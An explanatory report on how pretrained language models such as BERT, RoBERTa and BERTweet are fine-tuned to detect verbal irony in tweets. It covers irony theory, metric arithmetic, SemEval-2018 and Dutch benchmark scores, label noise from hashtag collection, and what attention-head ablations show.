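# What pretrained language models learn about irony: benchmark scores, ablations, attributions and probes

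## Irony, its cues and the classifiers trained to find it

Verbal irony is saying one thing while conveying a different, often opposite, evaluation. Almost any reader will understand that a researcher who posts "I love it when my paper gets rejected" is complaining. Irony detection is the branch of natural language processing that tries to get computers to recognise this from the text. Much of the demand comes from sentiment analysis, which automatically sorts texts into favourable and unfavourable. A program that takes "love" literally will classify the researcher's complaint as favourable. Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste (2018), in *SemEval-2018 Task 3*, cite a 2014 contest in which sentiment systems scored as high as 0.71 out of 1 on ordinary tweets, but only between 0.29 and 0.57 on ironic ones.

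Early detectors used hand-designed features, such as counts of exclamation marks or lists of positive words. The usual tool is now a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned statistical regularities of a language from very large amounts of text. The most relevant here are BERT (Google, 2018), RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019) and BERTweet (2020, trained on tweets). Researchers train these models further on posts labelled ironic or not ironic, often with good results. Good results have at least two possible explanations. The model may respond to the contrast that makes a post ironic, or to habits of wording and punctuation that ironic posts in the training data happen to share.

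### The clash and its markers

The contrast here is the ironic clash between the evaluation the words express and the one their subject normally deserves. In the running example, "love" is positive, but rejection is bad news for nearly every author. Replacing "love" with "hate" removes the irony.

A noisier version of the post might read "Oh, I just LOVE it when my paper gets rejected!!!", followed by an eye-rolling emoji. The interjection, the intensifier, the capitals, the exclamation marks and the emoji are irony markers, features that often accompany irony without creating it. The post stays ironic without them. *Interpreting Verbal Irony* (Ghosh, Musi and colleagues, 2019) follows the linguist Salvatore Attardo in distinguishing markers from "irony factors", such as the clash between "love" and "rejected", which can't be removed without destroying the irony.

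How strongly a marker indicates irony depends on the language and the corpus. In *Exploring the Impact of Pragmatic Phenomena on Irony Detection in Tweets*, Karoui, Benamara and colleagues (2017) annotated ironic and non-ironic tweets for eighteen markers, using 2,000 tweets in French, 550 in English and 500 in Italian. Interjections appeared in 12 to 14% of the ironic French tweets and 2% of the non-ironic ones. In English they appeared in 2% or less of either class, and in Italian they were about equally common in both. Emoticons were more common in non-ironic English tweets (10%) than in ironic ones (2 to 4%), but the sample had only 99 non-ironic English tweets, so the 10% represents about ten tweets. Words of opinion such as "love" were frequent in ironic tweets but had almost no correlation with irony, because many non-ironic tweets contain them too. The absence of a marker is also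 weak evidence, since most ironic tweets in all three languages had neither an interjection nor an emoticon.

Ghosh and colleagues call the clash explicit when both sides are present in the post, as "love" and "rejected" are in the running example, and implicit when the reader has to supply one side. "I love it when the editor replies within the hour" contains no unpleasant word, and readers will recognize the complaint only if they know that journals reject papers fastest when they don't send them to reviewers. Two expert annotators judged the clash explicit in 38.7% of 1,000 ironic tweets and implicit in 61.3%. Karoui and colleagues found that it was implicit in 66% of English tweets and 73% of French ones, but explicit in about two thirds of Italian ones. Some of the Italian tweets came from a satirical blog with an editorial staff, and none had been selected by irony hashtags. The counting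 rules also differ a little, because Ghosh and colleagues treat a clash between a text and a linked picture as explicit, so the exact shares are uncertain. There is little doubt, though, that a large part of irony depends on knowledge absent from the text. Even an explicit clash requires some, since the reader must know that rejection is unwelcome.

Not every ironic post has this kind of clash. Van Hee and colleagues keep a separate category for verbal irony without a reversal of evaluation, with examples such as "Yeah keeping cricket clean, that's what he wants". They also separate out situational irony, in which events defy an expectation and no speaker has to be ironic. Their example is firefighters whose own kitchen burns while they are answering an alarm. *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (Zeng and Li, 2022) gives the example of a lifeguard whom others have to save from drowning.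 A paper on how to avoid rejection that is rejected by the first journal would also be situational irony. Someone who reports that rejection in plain words is describing irony sincerely, yet datasets often give such reports the same "ironic" label as the running example.

Most of the linguistic studies that Zeng and Li review treat sarcasm as the kind of irony that aims to hurt or ridicule somebody. Computational work mostly uses the two words interchangeably, partly because people who tag their own posts do not distinguish between them. Here "verbal irony" includes sarcasm unless a study separates them.

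### What a detector would have to recognise

Two accounts of irony differ on what a hearer has to work out. In the older one, *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice held that speakers ordinarily follow certain maxims, such as not saying what they believe to be false, and that a speaker can flout a maxim by breaking it so blatantly that the hearer looks for another message. His example is a man who says "X is a fine friend" to an audience that knows X has just betrayed him. Since the speaker plainly cannot believe this, the audience takes him to mean the most obvious related proposition, the contradictory. Grice says that hearers draw on context and background knowledge, among other things, and that both parties must be able to assume they share them. On this account, a detector needs the literal meaning and grounds for thinking that the speaker could not mean it, but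 a single post often supplies little more than the literal meaning.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson explain irony as echo rather than reversal of meaning. As Garmendia (2018) summarises their view in *Irony as Echo*, an ironic speaker echoes a thought or utterance that she attributes to someone other than her present self, and expresses a dissociative attitude towards it. The echoed thought may be a general hope or norm. In the running example, the writer echoes the ordinary wish for news from journals that one could love. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, discuss a mother who looks at her child's filthy room and says "I love children who keep their rooms clean". Reversing the sentence gives the wrong meaning, because she does love such children, and the remark is ironic because it would be apt only if the room were clean. They also use echo to explain why people use praise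 to blame ironically much more often than they use blame to praise. People can always echo the hope that things will go well, but they can echo an expectation of failure only if someone held it. On this account, a detector has to identify an attitude and its target, and since attitudes come in degrees, some posts will have no clear yes-or-no answer.

Ordinary readers' interpretations of irony give some support to both accounts. Ghosh and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rephrase ironic tweets to say what the author meant. In a sample of 500 rephrasings, 42.2% replaced a word with its antonym and 28.4% used simple negation, which seems to support Grice's account. However, the workers had first read a dictionary definition of irony that mentions "the opposite of the literal meaning", which may well have influenced them. Other rephrasings fit the echoic account better, such as those beginning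 "I wish", which point to a disappointed expectation. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the theories complement each other. The disagreement matters less for detection, because on both accounts the reader has to compare the words of the post with what the situation deserves.

### How fine-tuning works

BERT and related models are encoders, which convert a text into vectors (lists of numbers) instead of generating a continuation. Fine-tuning turns an encoder into an irony classifier.

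A tokeniser first splits the post into sub-word tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 30,000 entries for BERT. Common words such as "paper" stay whole, while a stretched spelling like "looove" breaks into several pieces. The tokeniser also adds a special marker at the front. Each token then receives a starting vector, 768 numbers long in the base-sized models, that depends only on the token and its position.

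The encoder passes these vectors through a stack of layers, twelve in the base models. In each layer, every token's vector takes in information from all the others, in proportions that the model computes from the vectors themselves. The resulting vectors are contextual, so the top-layer vector for "love" differs between "I love it when my paper gets rejected" and "I love it when my paper gets accepted". The network could therefore represent a clash, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

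For classification one vector has to stand for the whole post. The usual choice is the top-layer vector of the special marker at the front, which has had the chance to collect information from every token. Call it h. A linear layer turns h into two scores, one for each class:

z = Wh + b

Here W is a table of 2 × 768 weights and b holds two more numbers, so this layer adds only 1,538 parameters to the roughly 110 million of BERT's base version. (Some implementations insert one further small layer before it.) The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

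p(ironic) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

Suppose the running example gets a score of 1.2 for "ironic" and 0.2 for "not ironic". The probability of irony is then 0.73, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the classifier labels the example "ironic".

Training compares this probability with the label using the cross-entropy loss, which for one post is −ln p(correct label). If the label is "ironic", the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31; if the label is "not ironic", it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. The training program calculates how each weight in the classifier and the encoder affects the loss and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over the whole training set, usually for a few passes.

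The loss measures only how well the model predicts the labels, so the model can learn any regularity that helps, whether it is the clash or an emoji. The weight updates also shrink as the prediction improves. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that class. This is −0.27 in the example above but only −0.01 when p is 0.99. If an eye-rolling emoji is enough to bring p that high, the model will learn very little more about papers and rejection from posts with that emoji.

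### Precision, recall and macro F1

Take a test set of 100 posts, 40 of them ironic, and a classifier that answers as follows.

| | Answer: ironic | Answer: not ironic |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic posts (40) | 30 | 10 |
| Non-ironic posts (60) | 20 | 40 |

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is 70/100 = 0.70. Precision for the ironic class is the share of "ironic" answers that are right, 30/50 = 0.60. Recall is the share of ironic posts that the classifier finds, 30/40 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

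F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

The same calculations for the non-ironic class give a precision of 40/50 = 0.80, a recall of 40/60 = 0.67 and an F1 of 0.73. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, here 0.70. It weights both classes equally, however many posts each contains.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. One entry in the contest that Van Hee and colleagues organised had a precision of 0.880 and a recall of 0.071. It was usually right when it labelled a tweet ironic, but it missed about thirteen of every fourteen ironic tweets, and its F1 was 0.131. Accuracy alone would have hidden this failure, because the entry scored 0.628, barely below the 0.635 of a simple word-based baseline whose F1 was 0.589. Which F1 a paper reports also matters. The contest ranked entries on the ironic-or-not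 task by F1 on the ironic class only, which for the table above is 0.67, where macro F1 is 0.70. That three-point gap is as large as many of the improvements papers report.

### Two behavioural tests

None of these measures can distinguish a classifier that tracks the clash from one that tracks emoji when the test posts have the same patterns as the training posts. Researchers often collect both sets by searching for the same hashtags. To tell the two classifiers apart, researchers can look inside the model, using attribution methods that estimate each token's contribution to a prediction or probes that test what a simple classifier can read from the model's internal vectors. They can also change the input in a controlled way and see how the prediction changes.

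The marker-removal test deletes cues that are usually dispensable. When the "Oh", the capitals, the exclamation marks and the emoji are removed from the noisy version of the running example, a classifier that tracks irony should still label it "ironic", though its probability may drop somewhat. But Ghosh and colleagues give "You are such a nice friend!!!" as a case of implicit irony, and without the surrounding conversation, the exclamation marks are nearly the only hint a reader has. If a classifier's label changes when they are removed, that isn't an error.

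The context test keeps the sentence the same and changes the text around it. For example, "I love it when my paper gets rejected" becomes sincere when it follows "I send nonsense manuscripts to journals to find out which ones check anything", because rejection means that the journal checked the manuscript. The classifier should then change its label to "not ironic". *The role of visual cues in detecting irony* (Giustolisi and Panzeri, 2021) used the same principle for its recordings. Actors told a story about a successful party and ended with "The party was really funny!" At least two weeks later, they told a story about a party that had flopped and ended with the same remark. People who then saw and heard single remarks without the story judged 86% correctly, after the experimenters had dropped the remarks that most people misjudged. These people could use faces and voices, but a text classifier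 can only use context to tell identical sentences apart.

A classifier can pass either test and fail the other. One that answers "ironic" whenever "love" and "rejected" occur together would pass the marker-removal test, because removing the emoji does not change its answer. It would fail the context test, because the story about nonsense manuscripts does not change its answer either. Another classifier might weigh the context perfectly but answer "ironic" only if the post also contains an emoji. Given the running example with an emoji, it would pass the context test by switching its answer when the context makes the remark sincere. It would fail the marker-removal test, because it would also switch when the emoji is removed from the ironic version.

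A classifier can also pass either test without detecting irony. If it labels every post ironic, its label won't change when the markers are removed, so the marker-removal test needs sincere posts with the same markers, such as "Oh, I just LOVE it when my paper gets accepted!!!". In the context test, a classifier whose confidence drops whenever a post gets longer may change its label because of the added length alone. The control is to add a sentence that doesn't affect the irony, such as "I submit most of my manuscripts on Fridays", and check that the label stays "ironic".

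A good classifier can still use markers. Speakers use them to make sure that others catch the irony, and human readers rely on them too. By the French figures from Karoui and colleagues, a tweet with an interjection would be ironic about six times in seven if there were equal numbers of ironic and non-ironic tweets, so ignoring interjections would make a detector worse. Markers become a problem when a classifier gives them more weight than the presence or absence of a clash in the text, or when their association with irony holds only in the data at hand. A word that merely correlates with a label in one dataset is a bias word, and an interjection that is good evidence in the French tweets would be close to worthless in the Italian ones.

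## Benchmark scores on English tweets collected by hashtag

Researchers usually test English irony classifiers on the tweets that Van Hee and colleagues released for their contest, SemEval-2018 Task 3. Scores on these tweets have risen since then, but comparing the published figures exaggerates the gain because papers report different measures. The ironic tweets also come from a hashtag search, which left patterns in the data that can help a model score well without detecting irony.

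### Collecting and labelling the tweets

Some Twitter users add #irony, #sarcasm or #not to a post so that readers catch the irony. Van Hee and colleagues used these hashtags to collect 3,000 tweets by 2,676 users from December 2014 and early January 2015. Three linguistics students, who spoke English as a second language, each labelled a third of the tweets with the hashtags visible. They judged 2,396 tweets ironic, and the other 604 were either not ironic or lacked the context to be sure. In a check on 100 tweets, agreement between annotators was 0.72 by Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

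To balance the classes, the organisers added 1,792 non-ironic tweets by the same users from the same weeks, none with an irony hashtag. They deleted the three hashtags from all the tweets and set a fifth of the tweets aside for testing. Then they removed from the test set any tweet whose irony nobody could recognise without more context. This removed about a third of the ironic test tweets and left 784 tweets, 40% of them ironic. They did not filter the 3,834 training tweets this way, so these can still include irony that is unrecognisable without its hashtag, as Turban and Kruschwitz (2022) point out in *Tackling Irony Detection using Ensemble Classifiers and Data Augmentation*.

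The contest had two tasks. In the binary task, 43 teams labelled each tweet ironic or not ironic. In the four-class task, 31 teams also had to name the kind of irony: verbal irony with a clash (1,728 tweets in the whole collection), situational irony (401) or other verbal irony (267).

The official measure for the binary task is F1 on the ironic class. A program that labelled every test tweet ironic would have a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 1, so it would still score an F1 of 0.57, close to the word-based baseline's 0.589. More than a third of the teams scored below 0.57.

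### Scores from 2018 to 2026

The official winner, THU_NGN, scored 0.705 with an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words. The team added sentiment scores and parts of speech to the input, and also trained the network to predict which hashtag the organisers had deleted. The winning score came from ten models voting on each tweet, and a single model scored 0.674, according to Ilić, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations for detecting sarcasm and irony*.

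The ranking counted only each team's last submission. The team UCDCC scored 0.526 on its last submission, but an earlier one reached 0.724. UCDCC fed different parts of a tweet to two identical LSTMs to try to capture a contrast between the parts. Teams could submit up to ten times, so 0.724 is the best of several attempts on the same test tweets and probably slightly overstates performance.

Ilić and colleagues put an LSTM on top of ELMo, an early model pretrained on about 800 million words of news. Their F1 of 0.696 isn't directly comparable to the winner's 0.705, because theirs must be macro F1, an average over both classes, while the winner's is for the ironic class alone. If their precision and recall, both about 0.70, described only the ironic class, accuracy would have been about 0.76, but it was 0.71. The winner's macro F1 works out at 0.73.

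The same mismatch exaggerates the gain from later models. In *A Transformer-based approach to Irony and Sarcasm detection*, Potamias, Siolas and Stafylopatis (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa and got an F1 of 0.78, or 0.80 with a recurrent convolutional network on top. They compared these scores with the winner's 0.71. Their own scores are again consistent with an average over both classes, so on the same measure their best model led the winner by about seven points, not nine.

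Two other 2020 papers used the official measure. *BERTweet* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2020) reports 0.746 for the BERTweet model and 0.710 for RoBERTa, both averaged over five runs. *Transformer based Contextualization of Pre-trained Word Embeddings for Irony Detection in Twitter* (González, Hurtado and Pla, 2020) reports 0.695 for a much smaller model, in which only the word vectors were pretrained.

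The table compares these scores on the 784 test tweets. A tilde marks a macro F1 derived from the published precision, recall or accuracy.

| Year | System | F1, ironic class | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Word-based baseline | 0.589 | ~0.63 | 0.635 |
| 2018 | THU_NGN, official winner | 0.705 | ~0.73 | 0.735 |
| 2018 | UCDCC, best submission | 0.724 | ~0.78 | 0.797 |
| 2018 | ELMo with LSTM (Ilić and colleagues) | – | 0.70 | 0.708 |
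| 2020 | Small encoder (González and colleagues) | 0.695 | ~0.67 | 0.670 |
| 2020 | RoBERTa (Potamias and colleagues) | – | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 2020 | RoBERTa with added network (Potamias and colleagues) | – | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 2020 | RoBERTa (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.710 | ~0.74 | 0.740 |
| 2020 | BERTweet (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.746 | ~0.78 | 0.782 |

BERTweet's macro F1 in 2020 was about the same as that of UCDCC's best 2018 submission, which used an LSTM. The best model in the table scores only two points higher than both.

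Newer results fall in the same range. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (2025) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet, a similar encoder, on 80% of the SemEval data and tested them on the other 20%. They scored between 0.70 and 0.78, though this split differs from the official one. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model given only a prompt with a few examples reached a macro F1 of 0.76.

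### General pretraining, tweets and model size

Pretrained models did not always outscore simpler ones. Potamias and colleagues also tested NBSVM and FastText, two simple classifiers that work largely from the words and short phrases in a text. Both scored 0.69, and the two versions of BERT scored 0.68 and 0.69. Only RoBERTa was clearly better. It has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was trained longer on ten times as much text, so the amount of pretraining seems to have mattered more than the kind of network.

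Even the original RoBERTa has no advantage over a simple classifier in *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020). *TweetEval* combines seven tweet classification tasks into one benchmark and uses the SemEval tweets for irony. It compares three versions of RoBERTa: the original, a version further trained on 60 million tweets, and a version trained only on those tweets. Averaged over three runs, the ironic-class F1 on the test set was 0.597 for the original, 0.617 with further training and 0.654 for tweets alone. The simple classifier, which counts words and letter sequences, scored 0.617.

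The same models scored higher on the validation set, a sample of the training data held back to choose settings. The original RoBERTa scored 0.737 there, 14 points more than on the test set. Between validation and test, the version with further training dropped by 13 points, the tweets-only version by 5 and the simple classifier by less than 2. Barbieri and colleagues suggest that irony on social media may differ from irony in ordinary text, and that a vocabulary built from tweets may help the tweets-only model generalise.

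Part of the drop occurs because only 40% of the test tweets are ironic, compared with half of the training tweets, and precision falls when ironic tweets are rarer. A classifier that finds 75% of the ironic tweets and mislabels 29% of the others would score 0.74 on balanced data and 0.68 on the test set, which accounts for about five points of the drop. The rest is hard to reconcile with the idea that the larger models had learned to recognise irony, because the organisers had removed the unrecognisable cases from the test set, which should have made it easier.

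Nguyen and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison of tweets with model size, since they fine-tuned every model in the same way.

| Model | Pretraining text | F1, ironic class |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base | Web text in many languages | 0.666 |
| XLM-R large | Web text in many languages | 0.708 |
| RoBERTa base | Books, Wikipedia, news and web text | 0.710 |
| RoBERTa large | Books, Wikipedia, news and web text | 0.732 |
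| BERTweet (base size) | 850 million tweets | 0.746 |

The larger versions score two to four points higher than the smaller ones. Pretraining on tweets adds 3.6 points at the same size, which puts BERTweet ahead of the large RoBERTa. These differences are small for a test set of 784 tweets, on which an accuracy of 0.78 has a margin of error of about three points either way. The fine-tuning procedure had a larger effect. The same base RoBERTa scored 0.710 here and 0.597 in TweetEval, where it had fewer training tweets and different settings.

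Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) report a much higher score for BERTweet, 0.821, in *TimeLMs*. They trained RoBERTa further on tweets and tested the resulting models on TweetEval. The model trained on tweets up to the end of 2019 scored 0.480 on irony, lower than a program that always answers "ironic" would score. The model trained on tweets up to 2021 scored 0.645. If general training on tweets explained BERTweet's 0.821, these two models should have benefited as well.

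Loureiro and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the labels may have leaked. BERTweet was the only model in their comparison whose pretraining data covered the period of the SemEval tweets, so it may have seen some of the test tweets with their hashtags still attached. In pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden tokens from the rest of the text, so whenever the hidden token was #sarcasm, it was in effect learning the label. Results on the other six tasks in the benchmark fit this explanation, since at least one of the two newer models beat BERTweet on each of them. However, irony scores in TweetEval vary a lot from run to run, so the results don't prove that labels leaked. Pretraining a copy of BERTweet without tweets from that five-week period would test this directly.

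### A model without word order

González and colleagues used a small model, with a single encoder layer on top of word vectors from 400 million tweets. On held-out training data, it did better without information about each word's position (a macro F1 of 0.652) than with it (0.601). Without positions, the model gives "I love it when my paper gets rejected" the same score as the same words in any other order.

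This model came within about a point of the contest winner on the official measure by labelling tweets ironic very often. With a recall of 0.949 and a precision of 0.548, it found nearly all the ironic tweets but also labelled about half of the non-ironic ones ironic. Its accuracy was 0.670, against the winner's 0.735.

González and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that detect irony. The layer has eight attention heads, each of which mixes information between words in its own proportions. They switched heads off in every combination and noted which were off each time the ironic-class F1 reached a new low. Four heads were off in more than half of these cases. Switching off those four together cut the ironic-class F1 from 0.716 to 0.566, while switching off the other four cut it only to 0.702. They take this as evidence that some heads specialise in irony.

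The result may simply reflect one group of heads pushing every answer towards "ironic" and the other group pushing every answer the other way. Switching off the four "irony" heads also raised the F1 on non-ironic tweets, from 0.619 to 0.695, and switching off the other four lowered it to 0.411. The model already labelled far too many tweets "ironic", so removing some of the push would help with non-ironic tweets. González and colleagues also selected the heads by how much removing them harmed performance, and measured that harm on the same tweets, most of which were training data.

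They next checked whether the irony heads concentrate on positive and negative words, as a comparison of evaluations would seem to require. In English they do not. Dictionaries of positive and negative words contain 34.7% of the words that the irony heads attend to most, and 34.7% of those for the other heads. (In a Spanish corpus the shares were 33% and 16%.)

Individual tweets look more promising. In "christmas shopping on 2hrs sleep is going to be fun", one of the strongest links runs from "sleep" to "fun", the two sides of the clash, but "christmas", "going", "2hrs" and "shopping" also have strong links to "fun". A model that gives "fun" a lot of weight in any tweet would explain this pattern at least as well as one that compares fun with lack of sleep.

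### Labels that depend on a missing hashtag

Deleting the hashtags changed what the labels meant. *Human and System Perspectives on the Expression of Irony* (Maladry, Cignarella and colleagues, 2024) reports that 19% of the tweets with an irony hashtag were not ironic, or not clearly so. In 52% of the ironic ones, the original annotators considered the hashtag essential for recognising the irony. *Exploring the Realization of Irony in Twitter Data* (Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste) gives the example "Cracking European atmosphere again at Anfield tonight #not". Without "#not", the tweet is a compliment to a football crowd, but it is still labelled "ironic".

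Deleting #not damaged some non-ironic tweets as well, because people also use it as a plain "not". One non-ironic example from Van Hee and colleagues is "Had no sleep and have got school now #not happy". Without #not, the tweet reads as ironic, because the writer claims to be happy about having school after no sleep, but its label is still "not ironic". Turban and Kruschwitz found a news item about men who "#plead #not #guilty" to murder, which says they plead guilty once #not is deleted.

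Maladry and colleagues relabelled the 2,396 ironic tweets without the hashtags to measure how many were still recognisable as ironic. The annotator who covered the whole set no longer recognised 665 of them (28%) as ironic. The original annotators had called the hashtag essential in 52% of cases, so Maladry and colleagues conclude that those annotators overestimated its importance.

The 28% figure depends on the annotator. Four annotators labelled the same 200 tweets, and the share each did not recognise as ironic ranged from 21% to 45%, with an average of 29%. The 28% may also be too low, because all 200 tweets had counted as ironic in the first round and at least one annotator, the study's principal investigator, knew this. Someone who expects irony will find more of it than someone who comes across the same tweet in a feed.

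The Anfield tweet contains no clash, so training can reduce the loss on it only by raising the probability of "ironic" for what the text does contain, such as "cracking", "again" or praise in general. If 70 of every 100 training tweets with bare praise have the label "ironic", the model minimises its loss by giving each of them a probability of 0.7, and it labels them all ironic. It will be correct for 70% of similar tweets from the same search, but wrong about most of the sincere praise that people write elsewhere.

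The collection method adds another shortcut. Every ironic tweet came from the hashtag search, while three quarters of the non-ironic ones came from the same users' other tweets. Using the same users controls for personal style, but not for other differences, such as topic or sentence shape, between tweets that people mark with a hashtag and those they don't. A classifier that only identified which source each tweet came from would have an accuracy of 87% on the full collection and an ironic-class F1 of 0.89. Every score in the tables above is lower, so a score of 0.75 or 0.80 doesn't rule out that a model uses this shortcut, though it doesn't show that any model does.

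There is also a limit to how well a reader could score from the text alone. Someone who recognised 72% of the ironic tweets and never made a false alarm would have an F1 of 0.84 against the original labels. A model that beat this on an uncleaned sample of the data would have to be using cues other than recognisable irony. The problem is much smaller in the official test set, because the organisers had cleaned it, but it returns in papers that make their own random split of the data.

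Better labels improved the scores only modestly. Maladry and colleagues trained BERTweet on each set of labels, using ten-fold cross-validation, in which every tweet serves once as test data. When they left the 665 unrecognisable tweets out of the evaluation, macro F1 was 0.786 for the original labels and 0.794 for the new ones. The model was more accurate on tweets that the annotators had labelled with confidence, and on tweets where they agreed. Recognising clashes would explain this, since obvious clashes are easy for everyone, but relying on markers would explain it equally well, since an "Oh" and three exclamation marks also make human readers more confident.

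Training on more tweets with hashtag labels has not raised scores. When Ilić and colleagues added about 26,000 tweets to the training data without checking their labels by hand, their model's F1 fell from 0.696 to 0.651. In the contest, the best entry with extra training data scored 0.622, ten points below the best entry without any. One team trained on 165,000 examples and scored 0.618. Van Hee and colleagues suggest as a reason that the extra data was labelled by different methods, often automatic ones.

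### Situational and other irony

The four-class task shows differences between types of irony that the binary scores do not show. UCDCC won it with a macro F1 of 0.507. Its F1 was 0.843 for non-ironic tweets and 0.697 for irony by clash, but only 0.376 for situational irony and 0.114 for other verbal irony. The best F1 scores by any team on these last two classes were 0.460 and 0.233, and several teams identified no tweets of other verbal irony correctly.

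Situational irony and other verbal irony had far fewer training examples, which must explain part of the gap in scores. Their tweets also contain fewer clear cues. "Most of us didn't focus in the #ADHD lecture" is situational irony, and it contains no praise that conflicts with its subject, so the reader has to know what ADHD is to recognize the irony. Van Hee and colleagues attribute the especially low scores for other verbal irony to the variety of tweets in that class. One example, "Human brains disappear every day. Some of them have never even appeared", has little in common with the others. In 2022 Turban and Kruschwitz improved significantly on strong baselines in the four-class task with a voting ensemble of several BERTweet models, but the same approach only matched the best existing systems in the binary task.

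Irony by clash makes up 72% of the ironic tweets in the collection. A binary classifier that found all of these tweets but missed every case of situational and other irony would therefore have a recall of 0.72, higher than that of the team that came second in 2018.

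## Hand-built features against pretrained models on Dutch tweets

The English benchmark scores don't show how much a pretrained model adds to simple word counts. Maladry, Lefever and colleagues at Ghent University compared the two approaches on Dutch tweets, using the same labels for both. *Irony Detection for Dutch* (2022) compared a classifier with hand-designed features to one pretrained model. In 2023 the team ran a larger comparison with five pretrained models, tested each group of features separately and read through the errors.

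### The Dutch corpus

Van Hee and colleagues collected the Dutch tweets as they had the English ones, by searching for #ironie, #sarcasme and #not. The corpus has 5,566 tweets, half of them ironic. Annotators classed 79% of the ironic tweets as irony by clash, 7% as situational irony and 14% as other verbal irony.

The labels are a little cleaner than the English ones. Only 217 of the 3,000 tweets with an irony hashtag were not ironic, compared with 604 in English, partly because Dutch speakers rarely use #not as a plain negation. However, this also makes a tweet's source a better shortcut for predicting irony. Since 92% of the non-ironic tweets came from outside the hashtag search, a classifier that only identified each tweet's source would be right 96% of the time, compared with 87% in English.

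Annotators considered the hashtag essential in 53% of the ironic tweets, such as "From your friends you get the best advice". The team deleted the hashtags but kept these tweets for training and testing, because dropping them would have left only 1,308 ironic tweets.

As in English, this limits how well a reader could score from the text alone. A reader who recognised the other 47% of the ironic tweets and never mislabelled a non-ironic one would have a macro F1 of about 0.715. If only 28% of the ironic tweets were unrecognisable, as in the English relabelling, the score would be about 0.86.

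### Five pretrained models and an SVM

The team held out 1,113 tweets for testing. Two of the five pretrained models were Dutch: BERTje, trained on novels, news and Wikipedia, and RobBERT, trained on web text. The other three were versions of XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on web text in 100 languages. They were the base model, a large model with about twice as many parameters, and the base model after further training on 192 million tweets.

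Their main rival was a support vector machine (SVM), which represents each tweet as a list of feature values and looks for the boundary that best separates the two classes. The team also trained a decision tree, which asks a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Both could draw on four groups of features:

- Lexical features make up nearly the whole set. More than 30,000 of them record sequences of up to four words and strings of three or four characters. A few others count stretched spellings, repeated punctuation, hashtags and capitals.
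- Syntactic features count parts of speech and names, and record whether a tweet mixes two tenses.
- Sentiment features count the positive, neutral and negative words that appear in four dictionaries.
- Semantic features record whether a tweet contains a word from any of 800 clusters of related words, such as "course", "academy" and "teaching". They also record whether its wording is more typical of a large collection of tweets with irony hashtags or of one without.

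The table gives macro F1 on the held-out tweets. The pretrained models' scores come from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Text Classification for Dutch* (De Langhe, Maladry and colleagues, 2024).

| Classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 0.77 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base, further trained on tweets | 0.75 |
| RobBERT | 0.74 |
| SVM, all features | 0.724 |
| BERTje | 0.71 |
| SVM, lexical features only | about 0.71 |
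| Decision tree, best 200 features | 0.667 |
| SVM, ten best features | 0.625 |
| Syntactic or sentiment features only | barely 0.60 |

De Langhe and colleagues also list the large XLM-RoBERTa at 0.72 in another table and don't explain the difference. The 2023 study itself reports 0.77. With 1,113 test tweets, each score has a margin of error of about ±2.5 points, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain.

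The scores of the feature groups can't be added up, because the groups overlap. A word like "awesome" is a lexical feature, but it also raises the adjective count and the count of positive words. The semantic group's slightly higher score than the lexical group's doesn't necessarily show that meaning matters more than wording, because the semantic group includes the comparison with tweets that have irony hashtags. That comparison is itself a measure of wording, based on a large amount of extra labelled text.

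The team chose the ten best features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. The measure favours common features. "Wat een verrassing" ("what a surprise") occurred four times in the training tweets, always in ironic ones, while "fijn" ("nice") occurred 96 times, 82% of them ironic. "Fijn" is a weaker sign of irony in any one tweet, but its mutual information over the whole training set is about eight times as high.

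Six of the ten best features were lexical, including "ooo", "such a", "awesome" and the placeholder for a link or picture. The others were the number of adjectives, two measures of positive sentiment and the comparison with hashtag tweets. None of them records what the tweet is about, so they can't represent a clash between praise and the thing being praised. They still scored 0.625, compared with about 0.50 for guessing.

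### How close word counts come

The best pretrained model scored 27 points above guessing, and an SVM with only lexical features scored 21 points above. A score in the low seventies on this corpus is therefore no evidence that a model compares evaluations. An SVM can learn that "love" and "rejected" go together in ironic tweets only if it has seen enough tweets with those words, and it has no general way to work out that rejection is unwelcome.

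In the 2022 study, the SVM was more accurate than BERTje (75.5% against 72.3%). It recognised 87% of the tweets with irony by clash, compared with 78% for BERTje. It also recognised more of the tweets with situational irony (27 of 36, against 19) and other verbal irony (55 of 85, against 46). Maladry and colleagues take these results as a sign that feature engineering is valuable. Some of the advantage comes from the SVM having labelled more of the test tweets ironic, 59% compared with 51% for BERTje. It was right less often than BERTje about the non-ironic tweets.

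The SVM correctly labelled 83% of the ironic test tweets, although the annotators considered only 47% of ironic tweets recognisable without the hashtag. If the test set had the usual share of unrecognisable tweets, the SVM must have labelled at least two thirds of those tweets ironic, compared with only a third of the non-ironic tweets. Either the annotators missed a lot of irony, or these tweets contain patterns that let the SVM predict the label without making the irony recognisable.

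Equal scores don't prove that BERTje and the SVM use the same cues, since two classifiers can be right about different tweets. The other pretrained models score higher, so they may have learned something that word counts don't capture. But the gap is only two to five points, and better coverage of informal spelling or synonyms could explain it as well as an understanding of irony could.

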